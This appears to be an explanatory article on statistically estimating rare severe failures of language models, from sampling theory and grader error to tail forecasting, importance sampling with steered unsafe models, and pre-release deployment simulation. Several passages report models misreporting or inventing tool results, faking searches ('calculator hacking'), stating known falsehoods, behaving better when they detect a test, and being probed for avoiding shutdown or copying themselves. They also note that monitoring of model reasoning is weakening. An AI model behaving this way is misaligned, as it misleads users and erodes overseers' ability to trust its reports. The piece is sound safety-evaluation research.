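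The correlation varies widely between tests. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured a correlation of 0.74 among variants of the same maths problem, which would make the 2,000 prompts equivalent to about 130 independent tests. The correlation among programming tasks from the same software project was only about 0.03, which would make them equivalent to about 1,200. When Qiu drew 100 maths problems from just ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

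A test with no failures can't show how strongly its results are correlated, because they are all the same, so evaluators have to get that estimate from elsewhere. Qiu found that the published results of ten earlier systems were enough to predict, within about 3%, how much a typical new system's scores would vary when its tasks came from a few projects. But Qiu studied ordinary mistakes in maths and programming, and severe safety failures may cluster either more tightly or less tightly than those.

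Running the same prompt several times raises the same difficulty. Kaur cites a test in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which the model answered each of 328 prompts five times and gave harmful replies to four of the prompts. The 1,640 replies were not independent tests, since about half the replies to one of those four prompts were harmful. The published count lets us estimate the share of prompts that lead to harmful replies, with an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the share of replies that are harmful.

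### A grader that errs more often than the model

If the true rate of severe failure is 0.01%, a test of 2,000 prompts will produce 0.2 severe failures on average. A grader that wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable replies will add about ten false alarms. Only about one flag in fifty would then be real, and the reported failure rate would be about fifty times too high. Even the two ordinary failures in the running example could be false alarms, because a grader that wrongly flags one acceptable reply in a thousand would flag two of a perfect model's replies on average.

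People can quickly check for false alarms by rereading the ten flagged replies. Missed failures are harder to find because they are somewhere among the other 1,990. If the grader catches only half of all severe failures, a clean result limits only the rate of failures it can catch, so the upper bound on the rate of all severe failures doubles to 0.3%.

Screening for rare diseases raises the same problem. One of the three researchers who wrote the paper on priors had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in an experimental programme, after about 13,000 negative results. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. Winkler and colleagues estimated that the test gave a false positive for one baby in 14,000, so the girl had about a 5% chance of having the disorder.

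If they had been cautious and used the rule of three's upper bound for the false positive rate, her estimated chance would have fallen to 1.8%. Assuming a less accurate test would therefore have made the baby seem more likely to be healthy. Similarly, an evaluator who assumes the worst about a grader's false alarms risks dismissing a correct flag.

### Inputs the test never contained

These bounds apply only to the pool the prompts came from. Suppose 1% of real conversations are in a language the test left out, and the model fails severely in 5% of them. Those failures add 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure rate, and no number of further prompts from the old pool would reveal them. If the evaluators know nothing about the missing 1%, they have to allow for the model always failing there, which raises the upper bound from 0.15% to about 1.15%.

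Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries. They may well resemble what attackers send, but finding no failures on them puts no limit on the failure rate in ordinary use, unless there is some reason to think the two failure rates are connected.

If evaluators sample 2,000 prompts at random from real conversations, any single kind of conversation that makes up more than 0.15% of use has over a 95% chance of appearing at least once. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops such bounds for the most common category that a sample has missed. But rarer kinds can together make up a larger share of use. If 100 kinds each make up 0.02% of use, for a total of 2%, about two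 thirds of them will be missing from the sample.

### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers who build software for aircraft and power stations faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a target for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even if a system meets this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. That figure covers only one of an aircraft's many critical systems.

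The rule of three works for hours as well as prompts, so showing by testing alone that a system meets the target would take three billion hours without a catastrophic failure. One copy of the system would need more than 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, with a prior that treats all failure rates alike. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t is

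t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 perfect hours, it therefore has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000.

Self-driving cars need less testing than that, but still more than is practical. If human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate, a car maker would need 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars are no worse. Showing that they are slightly safer takes far more driving, because there must be enough deaths to tell two similar rates apart. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, estimated that the testing would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, and concluded that test driving was not a practical way to establish safety.

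One option is to count a more common event. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags would protect passengers as before. On his reading of Kalra and Paddock's graph, a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016), replying under the same title, added that the cars would have to face the same conditions as human drivers, and equally often.

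An evaluator of chatbots could likewise estimate severe failures from a count of mild ones, but only if the ratio between the two were stable, as it is for crashes and deaths. It may not be, since an agent that often puts a list in the wrong order isn't necessarily more likely to delete a database.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that cheap computing also let engineers simulate far longer tests than they could in the early 1990s. The main doubt is therefore whether engineers can trust the simulation and the "oracle", which decides whether each output is correct. In a safety evaluation, the oracle is the grader.

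### Evidence other than test results

One objection is that developers don't judge a system by counting failures alone. They also know how they trained the model, how earlier versions behaved and what safeguards surround it. Some systems have also been very reliable without anyone proving it in advance. For example, American telephone exchanges, which ran on complex software, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

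Littlewood and Strigini accept that a company's record with earlier systems counts as evidence, and they tried to calculate how much. Suppose a company's methods have produced n systems, all of which met the required standard. For someone who started with no opinion about the methods, the probability that the next system will also meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes that is 6/7, which leaves a one in seven chance that the next system will fall short. The calculation also assumes that the next system resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Language models give little reason for more confidence than this, since even Fable 5.1 failed nearly 50% more often than its predecessor on Anthropic's tests of single harmful requests.

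Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini consider an engineer who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. The engineer would have needed to put that chance at 46% before the test. The test adds only four percentage points, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the engineer had good reasons for the earlier belief.

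Safety engineers disagree about what to do when the failure rates that matter are too low to measure by testing. The guidelines for aircraft software describe good practice but set no numerical target for software errors, because their writers found no method they could trust to measure such low rates. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice doesn't guarantee reliable software, and that the remaining doubt should be stated as a probability. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what can be demonstrated, because that limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its makers can collect.

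A skilled search for failures can provide much more evidence than its number of prompts suggests. In Kaur's example, a red-team campaign, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Testing 2,000 prompts without a failure reduces the odds that the failure rate is 0.01% rather than 0.005% by only about a tenth. The 90% and 10% are invented, though. To measure the first figure, the experts would have to try their methods on models known to be unsafe. A new model that detects the test may also behave better than it would in use.

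Designers can also build a system so that no single part has to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini report that British guidelines for nuclear power stations barred designers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they added separate safety mechanisms. If a filter stopped 95% of a chatbot's severe failures, whatever their cause, the bound of 0.15% would fall to 0.0075%. However, experiments with programs written by separate teams found that the programs failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every program. A request in an obscure code that gets past the model may also get past the filter, so the 95% would have to be measured on severe replies that the model had produced.

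## From a failure rate per query to failures in a deployment

The expected number of failures in a deployment is the failure rate multiplied by the number of conversations. In the running example, a rate of 0.1% and 5 million conversations a month give about 5,000 failures a month. The 95% interval for that rate corresponds to a range of about 600 to 18,000 failures a month.

### The expected number and the chance of at least one

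If each of n conversations has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others, then

expected number of failures = p × n

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−pn)

The expected number of failures is enough to plan for ordinary ones, but whoever approves the release will also want to know the probability of at least one severe failure. The table gives both figures for the running example, along with the probability that the original 2,000-prompt test would have produced a severe failure.

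| Rate of severe failure | Expected per month | Chance of at least one in a month | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of seeing one in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 2% |
| 1 in 1 million | 5 | 99% | almost 100% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 5 million | 1 | 63% | almost 100% | 0.04% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.05 | 5% | 45% | 0.002% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.005 | 0.5% | 6% | 0.0002% |

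If a model gets a million queries a day and fails on one in a million, the expected number of failures is one a day, but the chance of at least one failure on a given day is only 63%. The other 37% of days have no failures, and days with two or more bring the average up to one. The expected number and the chance are easy to confuse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* equates them in a footnote that uses this example.

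To keep the chance of a severe failure below 5% a month, the model in the example would need a failure rate of about one in 100 million. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take 300 million prompts without a severe failure, which is as many conversations as the deployment will have in five years. The largest deployments need even lower rates. OpenAI reported more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each user had one conversation, a failure rate of one in a billion would still mean about one failure.

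In practice some queries are far riskier than others. If query i has its own probability pᵢ, the expected number of failures is the sum of all the pᵢ, and

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

As long as every pᵢ is small, the probability of at least one failure is close to 1 − e^(−sum of the pᵢ), so how the risk is spread across queries makes little difference. The spread matters more when some queries are very risky. Suppose two queries have an expected total of one failure. If each fails half the time, at least one failure occurs in 75% of cases, but if one always fails and the other never does, a failure occurs every time.

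A few inputs can account for most failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models roughly 100,000 variants each of simple maths problems and took a majority vote over several answers to each variant. On one problem about juggling balls, about 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from variants containing the fraction 2/7. If users sent such variants twice as often as they appeared in the test, the number of failures on this problem would rise by about 80%.

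### Bad months

The expected number of failures stays the same whether or not failures are independent, because averages simply add up. Independence does affect how much the number varies from month to month. Suppose the true rate in the running example is exactly 0.1%. If the failures are independent, 95% of months will have between about 4,860 and 5,140 of them. If any two conversations have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation becomes

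√(np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

The second factor is the design effect again, treating the whole month's conversations as one cluster. With 5 million conversations, even a correlation of 0.0001 raises the standard deviation from 71 failures to about 1,600. A test of 2,000 prompts could not detect a correlation that small.

If a model fails 2,500 times in a normal month, but a faulty software update raises that to 52,500 one month in twenty, the average is 5,000 failures a month. No month comes close to that average, and a support team that planned for it would be overwhelmed in the bad month.

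When severe failures cluster, the chance of having at least one in a month can fall while the worst months get much worse, even if the average stays the same. If a model has one severe failure a month on average and the failures are independent, 63% of months will have at least one, but only 0.4% will have five or more. Now suppose severe failures happen only after a bad update, which goes out one month in fifty and causes fifty of them. The average is still one a month, but 98% of months have none. An official reviewing the first year's record would have a 78% chance of seeing no severe failures.

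Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on the company's status page, describes two faults of this kind. One bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's replies from 5 August to 4 September 2025, with more impact in the last week. Another affected some replies from Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 between 26 August and 5 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) adds that the company later counted three bugs, and that the problem had at first looked like normal variation. These bugs made answers worse rather than dangerous, but a bug in a safety filter would produce the same kind of cluster.

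Failures can also cluster across companies that use the same model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) gives the example of several insurers whose shared model misrepresents one type of building, which puts the same error into all their calculations. Changing supplier may not help, because the new supplier may use the same underlying model. The insurers could still make different decisions, since each has its own customers and adjustments. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) raises the same concern about large groups of agents, which might together create more risk than an institution can tolerate even when each looks acceptable alone.

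Using different models reduces shared failures but doesn't eliminate them. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), programs written by different coding agents and in different programming languages failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The older experiments with human programmers had the same result.

### Forecasting from the riskiest test queries

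A test that counts failures can't measure a rate of one in a million unless it has millions of cases. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) suggested measuring how close each test query comes to causing a failure and extrapolating from the riskiest queries. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

The calculation starts with the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a fixed query produces the unwanted behaviour each time the model answers it. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.001 gets a harmful reply about once in 1,000 attempts, so it will almost certainly pass an ordinary test, which runs it once. A query with a probability of 0.00001 will almost certainly pass too, so the test usually can't show which of the two is safer. Evaluators can estimate the probability by sampling many replies, or sometimes calculate it directly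 from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

Next, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

using natural logarithms. A higher score means a riskier query. The conversion spreads out the very small probabilities and turns the range from 0 to 1 into a scale with no upper or lower limit. Any point on that scale converts back into a valid probability, so the forecast can never exceed 100%.

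They then take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each against the logarithm of S, the share of queries that score higher still. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect these points to lie near a straight line. For a wide class of distributions, the highest of many random values follows a curve called the Gumbel distribution, and in its upper tail log S falls in a straight line as the score rises. So they fit

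log S = aψ + b

with a negative slope a. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. At that score S is 1/n, and therefore

log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

−log n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The last line in the paper has log n − b, but the line before it implies log n + b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with the correct sign.

Suppose a test shows that the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 0.001. Their scores are −2.22 and −1.93, so the score rises by 0.29 for each tenfold increase in the number of queries. A line through these two points (the real method uses ten) gives the following forecast.

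| Riskiest query in | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | −1.65 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2% |
| 1 million | −1.07 | 5% |

The probability rises more slowly at each step. If it had kept rising tenfold, as it did between the two measured points, it would have reached 10% at 100,000 queries and an impossible 1,000% at 10 million. The wrong sign would have been easy to notice here because it turns the 2% into about 99%. Jones and colleagues could hardly have made accurate forecasts with the wrong sign, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

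The 2% refers to a single query, and a deployment's total risk can be much higher. If 100,000 queries follow the line in the table, the riskiest 1,000 will together produce about 0.5 failures on average, so the chance of at least one is about 40%. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. To estimate it, they draw a failure probability pᵢ for each future query, using the test results for ordinary queries and the fitted line for the riskiest ones. They then calculate the chance of at least one failure as 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). They too found that the aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was likely to cause a failure.

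### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological topics. They had a model write 100,000 queries on each topic, used a small sample as the test, and treated a larger one as the deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were.

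If forecasts are accurate to within a factor of ten, a forecast of 2% could mean a true probability anywhere from 0.2% to 20%, and more than a quarter of the forecasts missed by more than a factor of ten. The average miss, measured on a logarithmic scale, was about a factor of 50. Most of the large misses must have involved tiny probabilities, though, because the forecasts differed from the true probabilities by less than two percentage points on average.

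The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases. For comparison, Jones and colleagues also extrapolated from a bell curve fitted to all the test scores, not just the highest ten. This "log-normal" method was too low in 72% of cases, often by a larger amount. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so both are biased, but a forecast that is usually too high is less likely to falsely reassure a developer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a way to score such estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

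For most of these results, "failure" meant that the model produced one particular sentence, whose probability is quick to calculate. A harmful reply in different words didn't count. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecast correctly exceeded 50% in 75% of the cases where a deployment query had an elicitation probability above 50% but no test query did. The team also tested the forecast on multiple-choice questions about a model seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Its forecast of the highest probability of a bad answer was off by five percentage points on average, compared with twelve for the log-normal method.

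Jones and colleagues simulated all their deployments, and none was more than about 1,000 times larger than its test. They expect the line to hold for larger deployments, but they didn't check this. Forecasting from 2,000 prompts to the running example's 5 million conversations would mean extrapolating by a factor of 2,500. Jones and colleagues also drew test and deployment queries from the same pool, whereas real attackers change their queries when they learn what works.

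### Why forecasts run too high or too low

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths to predict how cold it is further down. The prediction works if the pattern continues, but would be wrong if there were a warm spring at the bottom. Schwarzer and Niekum worked out when the pattern is likely to continue and whether the forecast is too high or too low when it doesn't.

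Chance variation in the test queries tends to make forecasts too high. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 test queries as a one-in-1,000 query, but by luck it may be a one-in-5,000 query. On average (on the logarithmic scale), the riskiest query is rarer than the method assumes. The fitted line therefore overstates how fast risk grows with the number of queries. This may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated risk more often than they underestimated it. In one of their experiments, the overestimates also grew as they forecast further ahead.

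The line's forecast is too high if the scores of the riskiest queries level off, and too low if they climb ever faster.

If the test is missing a kind of query that causes failures, the forecast will be too low, sometimes by a great deal. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses a trick that nearly always makes the model fail. A million real queries would contain about twenty of these, but a test of 1,000 will probably contain none. The test's ten riskiest queries will then all be ordinary ones, whose scores give no information about the trick.

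Real prompts also produced underestimates. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts that the compilers of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. So a developer can't assume that the method's errors will be overestimates just because most of them were in the original study. But the eleven results come from a single set of prompts and a narrow measure of harm, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of failure.

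### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test and a large simulated deployment, use the test to forecast how risky the riskiest deployment queries will be, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

The paper's main experiment was a game in which a small language model has to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were especially effective attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The paper's training method cut the squared error of the forecast on new passwords by a factor of about 60, so the typical error became roughly eight times smaller. Training the model only to leak less cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training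 made leaks far rarer.

A model can also become more predictable by becoming reliably bad. In one run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum prevent this by blocking any adjustment aimed at raising a query's risk. The training used only the first word of each reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. They therefore also checked 8,064 longer replies, in which the untrained model leaked the password 388 times and the trained model never did.

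The gains were smaller on the toxic prompts. A version of the training meant to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of about three and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 groups of prompts. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters. Because the training needs examples of the kinds of queries that will appear in deployment, it wouldn't help with an attack that nobody has thought of.

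### Making rare failures common

Jones and colleagues' method needs an elicitation probability for each query, and measuring a small one by repeated sampling is expensive.

Importance sampling, an older statistical technique, gets around this by sampling from a version of the model that fails more often, and then correcting for the difference. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, published in April 2026, applies it to harmful replies. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. They collect k replies from the unsafe version and estimate the original model's failure rate as

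(1/k) × the sum, over the harmful replies, of P(reply from original) / P(reply from unsafe version)

Suppose 100 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The original's estimated rate of harmful replies is then 100/500 × 1/2,000, or 0.0001. If the researchers had sampled 500 replies from the original instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply.

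In their tests, this took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000. An ordinary test can also miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with its most likely reply. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

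Small changes in wording had large effects. One request had an estimated failure rate of about one in a million on Phi-4, a Microsoft model, but the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings had a rate of 19%. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore of little use for predicting what happens when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words. The researchers estimated the rate for 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests and used those estimates to predict, quite accurately, how risky the worst of the remaining 70% would be. Because they split the set at random, rewordings of the same request probably ended up in both parts, and entirely new requests would be harder to predict.

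Importance sampling can give a wrong estimate without any obvious sign. Suppose the original model fails in two equally common ways, and the unsafe version almost always fails in the first. Most samples will then contain only the first kind of failure, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. When the second kind occasionally appears, the correction gives it an enormous weight because it is so unlikely under the unsafe version, and the estimate is far too high. Yang, Mittal and colleagues call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). They train the unsafe version to fail often while staying close enough to the original to keep the weights stable. They tested this on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish separately, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of the estimates on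 the older model GPT-2 were within about a factor of 16 of the true probability on average. Many of these events were as simple as a particular word appearing in the text, so the results may not apply to an agent that deletes a database.

Other researchers extrapolate from the unsafe version instead of reweighting its replies. Pernice and Aranguri blended Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with a copy that no longer tended to refuse. The logarithm of the rate at which the blends complied with harmful requests fell roughly in a straight line as the blend approached the original model. By extending the line, they identified the requests that the original would sometimes comply with, using up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. However, identifying these requests is easier than measuring how often the model complies, and the line may not be straight for other models.

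Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, developed this idea further and checked the estimated rates against direct measurement. In one example, a model had learned to write code that compares two secret tokens safely, and 2,000 attempts typically produced no failures either before or after that training. The researchers reversed the effect of the training and continued past the original model until failures were common. They then used a single batch of about 1,000 labelled attempts to estimate both the failure rate at that point and how quickly it would fall on the way back to the trained model. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the measured rate. Reweighting did better on short pieces of code that could go wrong in only one way, but it was sometimes far off on longer pieces that could go wrong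 in several, as under-coverage would suggest.

These methods all require access to the model's internals, or at least to the probabilities it assigns to each word, so developers can use them but most outside evaluators can't. Most also need a less safe version of the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by sampling from the original model and repeatedly shifting effort towards half-finished replies that seem to be heading for a failure, but its method still reads the model's internal state. Schwarzer and Niekum also point out that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous. The danger is minor if the failure is text that nobody outside the laboratory will read, but serious if an agent has access to real systems.

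### Severe outcomes from a model nobody can open

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely rare outcomes are, using only a model's replies. It expresses this as the exceedance probability, the chance that an outcome is at least as severe as a given level. Its main measure of severity is reply length, because a model that rambles for tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) wastes a lot of money.

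The method reaches rare outcomes in stages. It sends the model 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 10% that produce the longest replies. It then alters these prompts slightly to make new ones, keeping only those whose replies are at least as long as the shortest in that group. It takes the top 10% of the new set and repeats the process until enough replies reach the target. Each stage reaches outcomes ten times rarer than the one before, so the final probability is 0.1 raised to the number of completed stages, times the share of the last set that reaches the target.

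With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high reasoning setting, the target was a reply of 20,000 tokens. The cut-offs for the first three stages were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last set reached the target. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. It took 3,700 prompts. The same number of random prompts would be expected to produce only about one reply that long, too few for a useful estimate. For GPT-5.4 on its highest setting, the probability was 1.3%.

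Eshra and colleagues compared their method with direct sampling in four cases, and the average estimates agreed. They make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities. The method also needs a measure of severity that rises gradually, such as length. It would be harder to use on a failure that either happens or doesn't, like deleting a database, unless someone could score how close the agent came to doing it.

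One also cannot multiply these probabilities by the exposure. The prompts are 40-token strings that the researchers generate at random with a small language model, and they look little like what a customer would write. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, and warn against reading them as estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment. Multiplying one in 3,000 by the 5 million conversations in the running example would give about 1,700 runaway replies a month, but that estimate would apply only if users sent randomly generated prompts like these.

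## Predicting failure rates by replaying real conversations

Most of the forecasts described so far started from queries that a model wrote or that someone collected because they were harmful. A developer with many users has a better source in the conversations those users had with the previous model. OpenAI used such conversations to estimate that GPT-5.5 would potentially violate its harassment policy in 0.056% of turns. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., June 2026) reported how well such estimates matched what happened after release.

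### The five steps

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and throw away the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
4. The researchers add whatever the audit found to their list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and count. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
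5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation can't show how a user would have responded. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not improve the estimates much.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models of the GPT-5 series, 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 behaviours, of which eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were ways of misleading the user, such as claiming to have finished a task. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, but worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted for the earlier models.

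### What the forecasts got right

Knowing just whether a behaviour will become more or less common helps with a release decision. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's challenging prompts, a hard set that the company uses in its system cards and that covers only some kinds of disallowed content. In 13 cases, the real rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts predicted it in 7.

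Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the scores were tied each time, and the researchers counted a tie as a miss. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the hard prompts seven times. Counting the ties as misses still seems fair, because the real rate of extremist content changed and the hard prompts did not detect the change.

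Predicted and actual rates were also strongly correlated across 60 pairs of behaviour and model (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). This is limited evidence of accuracy, because some behaviours are over a hundred times more common than others and tend to stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the previous model's rates correlate with the actual rates almost exactly as well as the forecasts do. Predictions that were always three times too low would also correlate perfectly with the actual rates.

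OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
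| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This behavior was forecast to nearly disappear, but it became three times as common. If the 5 million monthly conversations in the running example had one reply each, the company would have expected 85 cases a month and seen 1,760.

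### Assuming that nothing changes

A much cheaper forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Before seeing the results, Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would do better than this, and they chose a rule for scoring the two:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Here N is the number of real replies checked after release, K is the number that showed the behaviour, and p is the forecast rate. The score is lower when the observed count is more likely under the forecast.

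The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but slightly worse on average. The test gave p = 0.66, which means that if neither forecast were better, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur by chance about two thirds of the time. Calculator hacking accounted for much of the simulation's worse average, but the simulation would have scored slightly worse even without it.

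Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on the larger changes, which matter more. It came closer than assuming no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. However, nobody knows before release which behaviours will change that much. Choosing them afterwards also favours the simulation, because assuming no change is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 for all of them.

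Still, someone who always assumes no change will never get a warning. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools' results about three times as often as its predecessor, which a company would want to know before release. The scoring rule also gives most weight to common behaviours, so a very inaccurate forecast for a rare one, such as extremist content, hardly affects the average, however serious the behaviour is.

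The forecasts tended to be too low, which is more worrying for whoever approves a release. They underestimated the rates of 12 of the 20 behaviours, including eight of the 11 kinds of disallowed content.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. The new replies and the original ones answer the same user messages, so any difference between them must come from the simulation or from chance.

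Most of the largest errors arose because the test setup did not perfectly copy the product. With a perfect copy, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that the test setup and ChatGPT used different software to generate replies, and says it has since fixed this.

Changes in use were less of a problem, but they won't always be. The rate of a behaviour often varied more from week to week within a single model's deployment than it typically did between successive models. OpenAI's repeated updates to the system prompt may explain some of that variation. A new tool could change people's requests more abruptly, and old conversations would contain nothing like the new requests.

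The check after release can't reveal failures that the graders miss, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the later count. If a grader misses half of all failures both times, the forecast will still look accurate. For behaviours such as deception, OpenAI's graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to judge what it intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute had expected. If models stop writing down their intentions, both the predicted and the measured rates of deception could fall even if behaviour doesn't improve.

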